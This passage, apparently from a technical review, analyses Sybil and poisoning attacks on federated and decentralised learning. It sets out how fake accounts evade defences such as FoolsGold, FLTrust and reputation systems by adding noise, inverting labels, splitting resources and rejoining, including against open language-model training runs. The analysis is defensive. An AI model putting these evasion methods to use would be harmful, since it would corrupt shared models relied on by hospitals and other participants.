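Another of their attacks gets round the filter. The Sybils compute how similar their updates are to one another and send poison only when the similarity is below a threshold. Otherwise they send noise. The server caught every attack that used a threshold above 0.27. At 0.01 the Sybils escaped detection but rarely sent poison, so the attacker needed at least ten Sybils for each honest client that held data from the targeted class. Fung and colleagues point out that the attacker doesn't know how many honest clients there are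 and so can't calculate how many Sybils to create. This seems a weak obstacle if accounts are free, since the attacker receives the shared model and can keep adding Sybils until the model makes the mistake the attacker wants.

In their 2020 paper, Fung and colleagues narrow the claim and present FoolsGold as a defence against targeted poisoning by clones that stay in the system. They say it doesn't handle either of the attacks above well, nor backdoors that attackers plant jointly. A fake account that leaves and returns under a new name also starts with an empty history.

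Privacy protection makes detection harder still. Honest clients add noise to protect their data, so a fake that also adds noise looks like a client following the protocol. *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* observes that this noise also masks the differences a server would use to detect fakes.

### Why no rule can always be right

A better detector might catch all these tricks, but an attacker with enough accounts can imitate a complete set of honest clients.

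Suppose there are two groups of ten hospitals. Patients who receive a certain drug usually survive in group P but usually die in group Q, perhaps because the hospitals in Q give it only to the sickest. Either pattern could be genuine, but only one group is real. An attacker has invented the other, with a separate set of synthetic records for each fake hospital. Each account, real or fake, trains on its records and sends the result.

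The server receives the same messages in both situations. This remains true over any number of rounds, because what an account sends depends only on its records and on the model the server sent out. So if the server's rule treats accounts alike, it produces the same model, or the same probabilities of each model, whichever group is real. If no single model is acceptable for both P and Q, then

$$\Pr(\text{right when P is real}) + \Pr(\text{right when Q is real}) \le 1,$$

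and in at least one of the two situations the rule fails at least half the time. The symmetry that stops the median at one half thus applies to FoolsGold as well, and to any future detector that looks only at updates.

An attacker who creates more than ten fakes gains a further advantage. If ten real hospitals face 30 fakes imitating Q, the server receives the same messages as when 30 real hospitals face ten fakes imitating P. A rule that protects the 30 real hospitals in the second case has to follow the larger group, so in the first case it follows the attacker. FoolsGold can favour a minority, as it did with ten clients against 990 clones, but only because it assumes that honest clients differ from one another more than Sybils do, which rules out one of the two cases in advance.

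An attacker who controls two of ten hospitals can't create this symmetry. Those two accounts can imitate a small honest group, but the server can still follow the other eight. This may mean ignoring genuine minorities.

The argument shows that some attack succeeds against every rule, but a particular attacker may not be able to carry it out. The attacker needs varied, believable records and separate training for each fake. The ten-hospital attacker might find this difficult, though Mozaffari and colleagues' image generator shows that data from a few real clients can help a lot. An attacker might not even need realistic records, because a server that sees only updates has little information about what realistic records look like.

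### Trusted data on the server

The server can break the symmetry if it has some data that it knows to be genuine. One way is to test each update on this data and reject those that make the model worse, but this can also reject honest clients. Fung and colleagues tried it with 10,000 trusted digits, ten honest clients that each held examples of a single digit, and five Sybils that relabelled 1s as 7s. Every client except the honest one with the 1s received a negative score, so the test would have rejected nine honest clients as well as the Sybils. An update that teaches the model about one digit can make it worse at the others.

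Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server take part in training instead. The server collects a small clean dataset, called the root dataset, and computes its own update $g_0$ on it in every round. It gives each client's update $g_i$ a trust score equal to its cosine similarity to $g_0$, or zero if the similarity is negative. Then it rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and takes the average, weighted by trust:

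$$TS_i = \max\bigl(0,\cos(g_i,g_0)\bigr), \qquad g = \frac{\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i}{\sum_i TS_i}.$$

FLTrust gives each account a trust score that doesn't depend on what other accounts send. It can therefore reject a lone corrupted hospital as easily as a fake account, and adding clones doesn't make any of them look more trustworthy. So Cao and colleagues allow the malicious clients to be either fake or compromised.

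Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on five image datasets and one of smartphone movement data, with fewer than 100 examples in the root dataset. The attacker knew every client's data and updates. In one test on digit recognition, an attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error rate from 10 to 90 per cent, while FLTrust's stayed at 4 per cent under every attack tried. Cao and colleagues then used Fang and colleagues' general method to design an attack against FLTrust itself. With 60 per cent of clients malicious, the error rate was still 4 per cent, the same as for plain averaging without an attack.

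That is much stronger evidence than a test against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, but the number of accounts still matters. Every update included in the average has a positive component along $g_0$, so the fakes can't reverse the server's direction, but they can turn the model away from it. If fakes send updates at an angle of 80 degrees to $g_0$ and vastly outnumber the honest clients, the average is also at almost 80 degrees. Its component along $g_0$ is then only about 17 per cent as long as $g_0$, while its component at right angles is about 98 per cent as long.

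Sideways movement is most dangerous where the root dataset contains no relevant examples. If a condition affects 1 per cent of patients, a random sample of 100 records has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of them. The server would then have little basis for detecting an attack on that group. The attack designed for FLTrust was meant to move the model against the overall direction of training, so testing it doesn't show how well FLTrust resists an adaptive attack on a rare class.

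Cao and colleagues also found that the root data must not differ too much from the clients' overall data. The consortium therefore needs representative records that are allowed to leave their hospital, and a hospital with unusual patients may get a low trust score even if its updates are honest. The root dataset is also a target, because an attacker who can alter it decides which updates the server trusts, however carefully the operator admits accounts.

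FLTrust may be easier to reconcile with privacy than FoolsGold, which requires access to individual updates. *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) describes a cryptographic protocol that securely computes FLTrust's trust scores and weighted sum.

Information reported by clients cannot replace trusted data. The defence in *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* starts when the model improves more slowly than expected. The server splits the clients into two halves, averages each half's updates, and asks randomly selected clients how large an error each average gives on their own data. It repeats this within the half with the larger error until about a tenth of the clients remain, then drops those for the round. With 20 of 100 clients malicious, this brought the error on MNIST back to 3 per cent, the same as without an attack.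 But the malicious clients in this test only added noise to their updates. If they also lied about the errors, they could direct the search towards honest clients, and with enough fake accounts they would supply most of the error reports.

### Keeping several candidate models

A server that can't tell which of two groups is real could train a model for each and choose between them later. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies when this is possible. It assumes that a share $\alpha$ of the data is real, possibly much less than half, and that the rest may be anything. The algorithm returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth.

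The reason it can work is that fake data close to the real data can bias the answer only slightly, while fake data far from it forms a separate cluster. For estimating an average, the error of the best answer on the list is at most of the order

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\alpha}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the real data, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

If $K$ honest accounts and $s$ fakes each supply one value, the honest fraction is $\alpha = K/(K+s)$. With ten hospitals and 90 fakes, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the error is on the order of $3.2\sigma$. With 990 fakes, it is on the order of $10\sigma$. The guarantee weakens gradually as fakes are added, whereas the median's guarantee disappears once half the accounts are fake. The list also has to grow, because 90 fakes can imitate nine more groups of ten hospitals, and 990 can imitate 99.

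A small amount of verified data is then enough to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues expect the number of verified examples needed to grow only with the logarithm of the list's length, so going from ten candidates to 100 roughly doubles it. An attacker therefore has to multiply the number of fakes to make the operator verify a few more records. In a hospital consortium, each member could perhaps make the choice itself using its own trusted records, if they include enough patients of the kind on which the candidates disagree.

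Choosing the best candidate from a list doesn't make that candidate more accurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced only low-accuracy lists, so the final answer had a large error even with trusted data. It looks for ways to make the list more accurate. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) applies the idea of partly verified data to labels from crowd workers. It proves that a learner can still find a good yes-or-no rule based on a threshold when most of the workers are adversarial and the others may make random mistakes.

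None of this is yet a usable defence for federated learning. The guarantees of Charikar and colleagues cover only convex problems, which excludes most neural networks, and the list gets longer with every new group the attacker invents.

### Newer claims to survive a malicious majority

*FedLAD* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) claims to resist a malicious majority without trusted data. The server writes each client's model as a row of a matrix and uses Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, to find rows that are combinations of other rows. It discards these redundant rows and averages the rest with equal weights.

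FedLAD therefore assumes that malicious models are linear combinations of other clients' models. That is true of exact copies, so the server would reduce 100 identical fakes to one. But ten models with millions of parameters, each trained on different data, are almost certainly linearly independent, whether or not some are poisoned, so under the stated rule the server should usually keep all ten. The published algorithm also counts any non-zero remainder as a new direction, so a copied model could pass after a tiny change to one parameter.

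Xiong and colleagues argue that discarding dependent models loses nothing, because the remaining models can still be combined to form any model the full set could. This is correct, but the server uses only one combination, the equal average, which can change a great deal when models are discarded. It also doesn't follow that the remaining models are the honest ones.

FedLAD was tested with ten clients, 20 to 80 per cent of them malicious, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and a set of news articles. According to the paper's abstract, the attack success rate stays low across this range. In the results section, however, it rises sharply once more than 50 per cent of clients are malicious on CIFAR-10 and the news articles, and once more than 70 per cent are on CIFAR-100. Accuracy drops sharply when 70 or 80 per cent of clients are malicious. FedLAD still did better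 than the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and two other defences, but the paper's argument for the method doesn't explain why.

The experiments made randomly chosen members of the original ten clients malicious and added no accounts, although the paper presents FedLAD as a defence against Sybil attacks. When 80 per cent of the clients were malicious, only two honest ones were left, so part of the loss of accuracy probably came from missing honest data.

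The malicious clients only swapped two labels and trained as usual. None of them adapted to the defence, for example by trying to make its model independent of the others. The experiments therefore do not show whether FedLAD would withstand an attacker who knew how it works and, judging by the algorithm, it probably would not.

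## Can an open system limit influence without checking identities?

If fake accounts can imitate honest ones, the operator can try to make each account take substantial resources to run, or make extra accounts useless. Neither requires knowing who anybody is. But both limit an attacker's influence only in proportion to some resource, such as computing power, and the attacker may have plenty of it. The operator also needs a way to check that each account does its share of the work, which is much easier when the training data is public.

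### Four limits on anonymous accounts

Douceur considers a network in which no authority vouches for identities. A participant can test strangers directly or accept those whom existing members vouch for. Douceur proves two limits on each method.

A direct test requires every account to do something that one machine cannot do for many accounts at once. The tester can send each account a large file of random data to store and later ask for excerpts. Alternatively, it can pick a random value $y$ and require the account to find $x$ and $z$ such that a hash of the three values joined together ends in $n$ zero bits. With $n = 20$, finding them takes about a million attempts on average, while the tester needs only one hash to check the answer.

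Even with a resource test, an attacker with $r$ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can hold $r$ accounts, because the test has to be easy enough for that participant to pass. If the test must admit a hospital with one old server, someone with 50 such servers can pass as 50 hospitals.

Unless the tester tests all accounts at the same moment, one machine can pass the test for each account in turn, and there is no limit on how many accounts it can control. Storage is a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for excerpts of a stored file for as long as the account exists. But to be a real test, the file must fill most of a participant's disk, which leaves little room for other work. Douceur suggests using data that somebody wants to store anyway.

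The other two results concern vouching. Suppose a system accepts any account that $q$ existing members vouch for. Attackers who control $q$ accounts can then admit as many fakes as they like. They can do this if there are at least $q$ of them, or if their combined resources equal those of $q$ minimal participants plus one more for each attacker, because direct tests then let them hold $q$ accounts between them. (The extra allowance covers leftovers, since an attacker with 1.9 times the minimum can still hold only one account.)

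Even an attacker with the minimum resources gains extra accounts if members test newcomers at different times. The attacker divides the honest members into groups of $q$ and uses the same machine to present a different account to each group in turn. Each account collects $q$ vouchers, so with $C$ honest members the attacker gets $C/q$ accounts, rounded down. With ten honest hospitals and three vouchers per newcomer, the attacker gets three accounts from one machine.

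The last two results are worse in combination. Suppose a server admits anyone with four vouchers. The attacker gets four hospitals to vouch for the first fake. Each admitted fake can vouch for the next, so the second needs only three hospitals, the third two and the fourth one. This uses up all ten hospitals, but the attacker's four accounts can now vouch for any number of others. If the server requires $q$ vouchers, the attack takes $q(q+1)/2$ honest members, so in a network of 1,000, one weak machine can defeat any requirement of up to 44 vouchers. A requirement of 45 would stop this particular attack, but honest newcomers would have to find 45 members willing to test them.

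Douceur concludes that anonymous testing works only if participants have nearly identical resources, everyone tests all accounts at once, and accepting an account requires more vouchers than there are faulty participants in the whole system. He considers these conditions unrealistic for a large network.

### Counting resources instead of accounts

The first of these limits is a problem mainly because every account has an equal say. An operator can instead give each account a weight that depends on the resources behind it. Let $w(x)$ be the weight of an account with $x$ units of some resource, and suppose that an attacker divides $R$ units equally among $m$ accounts. Splitting pays if

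$$m\,w\!\left(\frac{R}{m}\right) > w(R).$$

The table shows the attacker's total weight for 100 units under five rules.

| Weight of an account with $x$ units | One account | Ten accounts | A hundred accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 10 | 31.6 | 100 |
| $x$, but at most 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| $x + 1$ | 101 | 110 | 200 |
| $x^2$ | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

If an account's weight is proportional to its resources, a participant gains nothing by splitting them across accounts. If weight is the square root of resources, 100 units give 10 votes in one account but 100 votes when split evenly across a hundred. A square-root rule meant to restrain the largest participants therefore restrains only those who don't split. Suppose ten honest participants hold 100 units each in single accounts, for a total of 100 votes. An attacker who splits 100 units across a hundred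 accounts has as many votes as all of them combined, with one eleventh of the system's total resources. Splitting also gets around a cap on each account's weight.

Squared weight removes the incentive to split but creates an incentive to merge, so the largest participant or alliance dominates. A rule that rewards neither splitting nor merging must satisfy $w(x+y) = w(x) + w(y)$ for all amounts $x$ and $y$. Since weights can't be negative, only proportional weight satisfies this condition.

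When weight is proportional to a resource, an attacker who adds $A$ units to an honest total of $H$ has a share of $A/(H+A)$, however many accounts they use. To reach one half, the attacker needs as much of the resource as all honest participants combined. Robust aggregation's guarantees become meaningful again, because the operator can hope that attackers hold a minority of the resource even when they hold a majority of the accounts.

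Proportional weight also gives the most influence to whoever has the most of the resource, which may have little to do with the value of a contribution. If a hospital consortium weighted its members by computing power, a small clinic with unusual patients would have little influence. The number of patient records would be a more sensible measure, but the server can't verify it.

### Free starting weight and replaceable accounts

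The rule $x+1$ in the table is almost proportional, but it gives every account one unit of weight even if the account holds none of the resource. With a starting weight of $w_0$, the attacker's total is $R + m w_0$, which has no upper limit. Even if $w_0$ is only 0.01, registering 100,000 accounts adds 1,000 units. If joining uses up $c$ units of the resource, each extra account still increases the attacker's total whenever $w_0 > c$. Newcomers should therefore start with no more weight than the resource used to join would otherwise have given them, and with no weight if joining uses none.

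Reputation systems often give newcomers a good deal more. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), Jia, Xu and colleagues propose one for federated learning without a central server. After each round, at least three other participants test whether an update improves the model on public test images, and vote. Each account has a success count $\alpha$ and a failure count $\beta$, both of which fade by 5 per cent per round, and its reputation is

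$$r = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

Both counts start at 1, so a newcomer has a reputation of 0.5. An account's weight in the average is its reputation multiplied by the size of its dataset.

Jia and colleagues estimate that a panel of three gives the wrong verdict at most 16.9 per cent of the time. At that error rate, an account's reputation settles at about 0.83 if its updates always help and about 0.17 if they always harm. A newcomer therefore has 60 per cent of the weight of a proven account with the same amount of data. An attacker needs 17 new fake accounts, instead of 11, to outweigh 10 proven hospitals.

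An account with a reputation of 0.17 can triple its weight by leaving and rejoining under a new name. An attacker with free accounts would use each one briefly and replace it before a low score took effect. Reputation works better against a takeover, because the attacker can't replace a captured hospital with a new one at will. But a captured account that begins at 0.83 and attacks in every round takes about 14 rounds on average to fall to a newcomer's level.

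OpenCLAW-Nexus partly protects against attackers who replace their accounts. A newcomer cannot coordinate aggregation or take part in the most important votes for 100 cycles. It can still be chosen to train, because reputation counts for only 30 per cent of the score that determines who takes part in a round. A newcomer loses about 0.1 points compared with a proven account. Hardware counts for 40 per cent, so an attacker with better machines can make up the difference.

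In a test on 1,000 machines, 20 per cent of them Byzantine, the system's CIFAR-10 model reached 72.6 per cent accuracy, within half a percentage point of FLTrust. Jia and colleagues also report that, during an attack with 300 Sybils, the network's decisions on whether to accept a new model were correct 84.2 per cent of the time. The figure was 62.8 per cent when computing power determined the votes and 47.6 per cent when financial stakes did. This result covers only voting, where the waiting period applies, and doesn't measure how newcomers' updates affect the model. The comparison also depends on how much computing power and money the Sybils had, since splitting either among more accounts adds no voting power.

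A reputation is thus worth about as much as the work needed to replace it. If earning one takes $c$ units of honest work, an attacker who gains more than $c$ from a single attack can lose the account, earn another and still come out ahead.

### Making the training work the test

A system can make newcomers earn their influence by doing computation that training needs anyway. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for volunteers who pool their computers to train a model on public data.

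In one protocol, a public random number determines which examples each participant uses in each step, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Participants publish a hash of their result before they know who will be checked. Randomly chosen checkers then redo the work of others. If a checker reports a mismatch, everyone else repeats the calculation and bans either the participant whose result was wrong or the checker who made a false accusation.

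The basic protocol has a fixed list of participants that can only shrink. To let others join during training, Gorbunov and colleagues add a trial period. The other participants check a newcomer's results but leave them out of the model, and the newcomer can't act as a checker. It becomes trusted after $T$ of its results have passed random checks. From then on, a single missing or incorrect result gets it banned.

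This answers Douceur's objection that one machine can pass tests one after another. Every account has to produce a result in every step, so the test never ends and all accounts take it at once. Suppose an attacker has one machine and uses it for account A in a share $p$ of the steps and for account B in the rest. In the other steps, each account publishes a made-up hash. The expected number of accounts that survive $T$ honest checks is

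$$p^T + (1-p)^T .$$

With $T = 10$ and the machine's time divided equally, this is 0.002, compared with 1 if the machine works for only one account. The chance that both accounts get through is about one in a million. Gorbunov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can keep trying and recommend setting $T$ high enough to make the chance of success negligible.

The calculation counts only checks by honest participants. If 40 per cent of the checkers already belong to the attacker, they can approve anything, so an account that does no work passes ten checks with probability $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 9,500. When accounts are free, the attacker can keep trying with thousands of them. With 30 checks the chance is below one in 800 billion, but honest newcomers then spend three times as long doing work that doesn't improve the model. The protocol also admits at most one untrusted account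 for every two trusted ones and makes the rest wait. This stops newcomers from overwhelming the checkers, though an attacker could presumably fill the queue with idle accounts to delay honest volunteers.

Without identity checks, a banned attacker can return under a new name after another trial period, so the trial should last longer than the model takes to recover from an attack. In the experiments, when almost half the participants were malicious, a trial lasting 10 per cent of total training time was more than three times as long as the slowest recovery. With a trial of that length, one machine could attack at most about ten times in a run.

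All of this assumes that attackers hold less than half the computing power. The real limit is slightly lower, because malicious checkers needn't check one another and can use the time they save to support more accounts. Gorbunov and colleagues call the joining rule a heuristic and give rigorous guarantees only for a fixed set of Byzantine participants.

Their experiments also used a fixed set of participants. In one, 7 of 16 participants attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with six methods, and the model recovered from all six when two participants per step acted as checkers. In the largest, 31 of 64 machines attacked the training of a language model, and the others had banned all 31 within 150 steps. These are strong results against corrupted members, but nobody in the experiments split a machine between accounts or rejoined after a ban, so only the calculation supports the defence against Sybils.

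The method doesn't work for the hospitals. A checker can repeat a calculation only if it has the same data, and the consortium exists because hospitals can't share theirs.

### Links between honest and fake accounts

In decentralised learning, the links between participants are another scarce resource. There is no server, so each participant averages its own model with those of its neighbours in a network. Suppose an honest participant has eight neighbours and gives all nine models equal weight. If only one neighbour is a Sybil, it controls one ninth of the average, however many other accounts the attacker has. The attacker's direct influence on honest participants therefore depends on the number of attack edges, the links between Sybils and honest participants.

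If people accept links only from those they know, an attacker must deceive someone to gain each attack edge, and extra Sybils behind the same edge add little influence. This limits fake accounts better than takeovers, because an attacker who captures a participant with eight honest neighbours gets eight attack edges at once.

In *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023) study a network without that protection. Their attacker can create any number of Sybils and link them to any honest participants. The only restriction is a cap on links per account, set at eight in the experiments. Reaching all 99 honest participants once therefore took at least 13 Sybils, but the cap does not limit the attacker's total number of links if it can create accounts freely.

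The SybilWall defence relies on similarity between models. Each participant applies a version of FoolsGold to its neighbours' models and always gives its own model full weight. An attacker could get round this by linking each honest participant to only one Sybil, so that no participant has two Sybils to compare. SybilWall therefore makes participants pass on signed records of other participants' past models, mostly from nearby parts of the network. A participant can then compare a neighbour's model with that of a Sybil attached elsewhere.

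On Fashion-MNIST, an attack with four attack edges per honest participant did not affect SybilWall or FoolsGold but succeeded against most of the other rules tested. On MNIST, attacks against SybilWall became less successful as the number of attack edges per honest participant rose from 0.1 to 2. Werthenbach and Pouwelse conclude that extra Sybils weaken an attack, so attackers have no reason to create them. However, a lone attacker still succeeds, and backdoors slowly became more effective over long training.

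The result depends on the Sybils sending nearly identical models. Werthenbach and Pouwelse assume that the attacker can't train a separate model for each Sybil, but they admit that a click farm with many devices could. They also mention that Sybils might add noise to unimportant parameters. The experiments used a fixed network, so they did not test accounts that leave and return.

SybilWall also needs every participant to have at least one honest neighbour. To ensure this, Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest an invitation-only network whose members are accountable for those they invite. That would again make links hard to form, but it is a form of admission control, which they criticise elsewhere for making it harder to join.

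### Two open training runs in 2026

Two recent projects trained language models on machines that anyone could contribute. Both had to handle work from unreliable strangers, and both checked it differently from Gorbunov's protocol.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Participants registered an identifier on the Bittensor blockchain and needed their own online storage. Hardware was the main cost of taking part, and a far higher barrier than the price of an account, since each participant was expected to run at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips.

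A scoring system called Gauntlet determined which participants' updates were used. In each round of about 20 minutes, a validator measured how much a sample of the updates reduced the model's error on small batches of text, and it kept a running ranking of participants. To catch copying, it assigned each participant specific training data and gave a negative score to any update that improved the model more on random data than on the assigned data. The validator then selected at most 20 updates and scaled them relative to their median length, so that no single update could dominate the average.

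Every selected participant therefore had roughly the same weight, whatever its hardware. An owner of 16 chips could get one place with one account or two places with two, so anyone with more than the minimum could gain influence by splitting. This does no harm if both accounts do honest work. An attacker who wanted 11 of the 20 places would need 88 chips if each account really did a full share. Fewer accounts might be enough to do damage, as with norm clipping.

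Gauntlet checks whether an update is useful, not how much work went into it. An attacker could perhaps train one good update, adjust it slightly to fit each account's assigned data, and so run several accounts on the hardware needed for one. Measuring error on ordinary text is also unlikely to reveal a backdoor that responds only to a rare phrase. Lidin and colleagues report that the scoring filtered out weak and suspicious submissions, leaving on average 16.9 of the 24.4 active participants in each round. They describe no experiment testing whether Gauntlet would detect one owner running several accounts.

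Their count of participants illustrates the difficulty. At least 70 identifiers contributed during the run, which Lidin and colleagues call a lower bound on the number of distinct participants because an identifier can change owners. But one owner can also hold several identifiers, so there may have been fewer than 70 participants.

The second run had a much lower hardware requirement. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards, helped train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. Avraham and colleagues estimated that contributors also needed an internet connection of 113 to 186 megabits per second, depending on the number format, and refused machines with too little bandwidth or too much latency.

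A central service called the Authorizer admitted machines to the run. It verified that they were running the project's software, assigned them to one of the model's stages, and controlled how quickly new machines joined. The run was open to anyone but still had some central control. The operator's own machines also computed the averages and ran the first and last of the seven stages, so someone who attempted the piecewise Sybil attack would still lack those two stages.

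Newcomers usually started with no weight, to keep old parameters out of the average. A machine's copy of its stage was normally out of date by the time the download finished, so for 400 steps the machine received the others' averages without contributing to them. For another 100 steps it processed training data, but its results still didn't count. It then gained full weight without anybody judging the quality of its work.

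After that, a machine's weight was proportional to the number of training samples it had processed since the last average. If those counts are accurate, this is the one rule under which splitting gains nothing, since two accounts that share a graphics card process no more samples than one. But in the published algorithm, each machine reports its own count, so a modified program could report a thousand times the true number. The average is a plain weighted mean with no robust rule, so one such machine could do a great deal of damage.

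The main protection is the Authorizer's software check. Other safeguards, such as a program that shuts down a machine after detecting invalid values or repeated failures, help only if the owner leaves them in place. The system's security therefore depends more on whether an owner can pass the check while running altered software than on how many accounts the owner holds.

Avraham and colleagues used the run to study accuracy, speed, and how to absorb machines that come and go, and it did well on all three. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the training error stayed close to that of a conventional run. This is good evidence that such a system can survive unreliable participants. But a hostile machine, unlike one that drops out, keeps sending parameters chosen to do harm. An attacker who rejoined under new names would also look much like ordinary traffic, because machines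 were already joining about twice each.

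## What does checking identities stop, and what does it leave?

Governments license hospitals, so the ten hospitals, unlike an anonymous network, can ask a health ministry which applicants are real and turn the others away. This stops the stranger from registering ten invented hospitals. But a real hospital that sends harmful updates still passes the check, and so does anyone who has bought, rented or stolen a genuine account.

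### What each check ties an account to

| Check | Ties an account to | Whom the operator has to trust | How an attacker gets one more account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | A phone number | Phone companies | Buys another number |
| Device attestation | A genuine phone running the genuine app | The maker of the phone or its software | Buys another phone |
| Institutional credential | A licensed organisation | The ministry or board that issues credentials | Deceives or bribes the issuer |
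| Personhood credential | One human being | Whoever enrolled that person | Pays another person |

Most online platforms confirm a new account by sending a code to a phone, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy*. Entering the code shows only that somebody can read messages sent to that number, and one person can have many numbers.

Google wanted phones to take part in its federated learning system anonymously, so it could not ask users who they are. Instead, according to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), the system uses an Android device attestation service that helps ensure that only genuine devices and applications join. An emulated phone should fail this test, so an attacker needs a physical phone for each fake account, which Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate costs about $25. The 2019 paper also claims some protection against poisoning through compromised devices,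 presumably because malware that replaces the training code would be detectable. Someone who types nonsense into a genuine keyboard app would still pass.

*Proof-of-Personhood* (Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues) proposed tying accounts to people as an alternative to computing power or money in cryptocurrencies. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes later designs, in which an issuer checks that a user is a real person and gives them a credential. The user can then prove this to a service provider without revealing anything else. To stop a Sybil attack, the issuer also has to make sure that nobody enrols twice, since one person could otherwise collect a hundred credentials. Some issuers scan irises to prevent this, some designs rely on national identity registers, and one network made everybody take a test at the same moment.

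### A credential check for hospitals

In the system that Tertulino and colleagues built, a hospital creates a cryptographic key pair and shows its licence to an issuer, such as a health ministry. If the licence is valid, the issuer signs a digital credential that states the hospital's blockchain address and an expiry date. A program on the blockchain, called the registry, checks the signature and lists the hospital as a member. In every round, the hospital sends the registry a hash of its update, which serves as a fingerprint, and sends the update itself to the server. The server uses an update only if its fingerprint matches one that the registry accepted from a current member.

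The issuer can revoke a hospital's credential at any time, and the registry then rejects that hospital's submissions. Revocation is much more effective here than in a system where anyone can open an account, because an attacker who loses a credential can't simply register again.

Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that the server could keep Sybils out just as well without a blockchain, by checking ordinary digital certificates at negligible cost. The blockchain adds a record of admissions that every hospital can audit without trusting the server's operator. At the prices the researchers assume, recording one round for ten hospitals costs about $28 on Ethereum's main network and 14 cents on Arbitrum, a cheaper network built on top of it. Even with this record, the hospitals still have to trust the server to combine exactly the updates that passed the check.

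### Fake hospitals in the experiment

Tertulino and colleagues compared this gate with six methods that combine updates without checking identities. In their simulation, ten hospitals trained a model on MIMIC-IV records to predict death in hospital, and between 2 and 15 Sybils joined from round 10 of 50. The model was small, with 4,225 parameters and seven inputs per patient, including age, sex and the number of diagnoses.

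They measured the model by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a model below 0.5 ranks patients the wrong way round more often than not. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 0.874.

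In the simplest attack, every Sybil sent the same random vector. With plain averaging, two Sybils reduced the model's AUC to 0.826 and five reduced it to 0.568. The median kept the AUC at 0.892 with five Sybils (33 per cent of participants), but with ten (50 per cent) it produced a model that gave every patient the same score, an AUC of 0.500. Norm clipping still scored 0.880 with ten Sybils but fell to 0.435 with 15. It cut every update to the median length in that round, which was the length of an honest update until the Sybils had a majority. FoolsGold detected the identical updates and scored 0.888 however many Sybils there were.

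The Sybils then added noise to their updates so that they no longer resembled one another. Five noisy Sybils reduced FoolsGold to 0.464. FoolsGold gave them about a third of the weight at first and all of it by round 26, because the honest hospitals now looked like the colluding group. Krum, which had failed against ten identical Sybils, reached 0.897 against ten noisy ones, because the noise scattered them too widely for any of them to get the best score.

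With much less noise, FoolsGold and Krum both held at about 0.893 against ten Sybils, but the median fell back to 0.500. No single noise level defeated every rule, so the attacker has to know or guess which rule the server uses. An attacker who receives the shared model after every round could probably find out by trying several levels.

The most realistic Sybils trained on genuine patient records with the outcomes inverted. The table gives the AUC, averaged over three runs.

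| Defence | Five Sybils (33%) | Ten Sybils (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Norm clipping | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Gate with plain average | 0.872 | 0.873 |

Krum's AUC of 0.113 comes from a model that learned the task well but swapped survival and death. Reversing its ranking would give an AUC of 0.887, almost the same as with five Sybils. A hospital that tested this model on its own patients would notice the reversal at once. Norm clipping did little even against five Sybils, because updates computed from real records have an ordinary length. FoolsGold did well because the Sybils' updates resembled one another. Combining inverted records with added noise might have defeated FoolsGold, but Tertulino and colleagues did not test this.

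The gate with plain averaging stayed near 0.873 against every kind of Sybil, and the gate with the median reached 0.893 in the tests with identical Sybils. The Sybils had no credentials, so the server never used their updates, and the experiment became ordinary training with ten honest hospitals. Any check that worked correctly would have produced the same figures.

The experiment confirms that the software enforces the rule. The registry rejected all 15,785 submissions from Sybils during training. In separate tests it also rejected a forged credential, an expired one, one that belonged to somebody else, and one that an attacker reused after it was revoked. The experiment does not test how well a ministry can tell a real hospital from an invented one, because Tertulino and colleagues assume that the issuer is honest and that nobody has stolen its signing key.

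The gap between 0.873 and 0.893 is unrelated to identity. Plain averaging drifted in some runs as training went on, and using held-out records to choose the best round raised its score to 0.889.

### Malicious members in the experiment

Another experiment had no Sybils, but the one or two largest hospitals trained on inverted outcomes from round 10. They held valid credentials, so the gate admitted their updates.

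With two malicious hospitals and plain averaging, the AUC fell to an average of 0.411 over three runs, which ended at 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204. With one malicious hospital the average was 0.746, mostly because one run ended at 0.480 while the other two stayed above 0.87. These runs show that one malicious hospital can ruin the model, but three runs are too few to say how often it would.

Hospitals that trained alone on their own records reached 0.852 on average, and joining the consortium raised this by only 0.017 when there was no attack. On average, a hospital would therefore have done better alone than in a consortium that verified every member's credentials but then took a plain average that included one malicious member.

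Replacing the average with the median solved the problem in these tests. The AUC was 0.894 with one malicious hospital and 0.893 with two. The median also counts every hospital equally, so the two largest lost the extra weight their size had given them. It would presumably also protect against a member that exaggerates its number of records, though Tertulino and colleagues did not test this.

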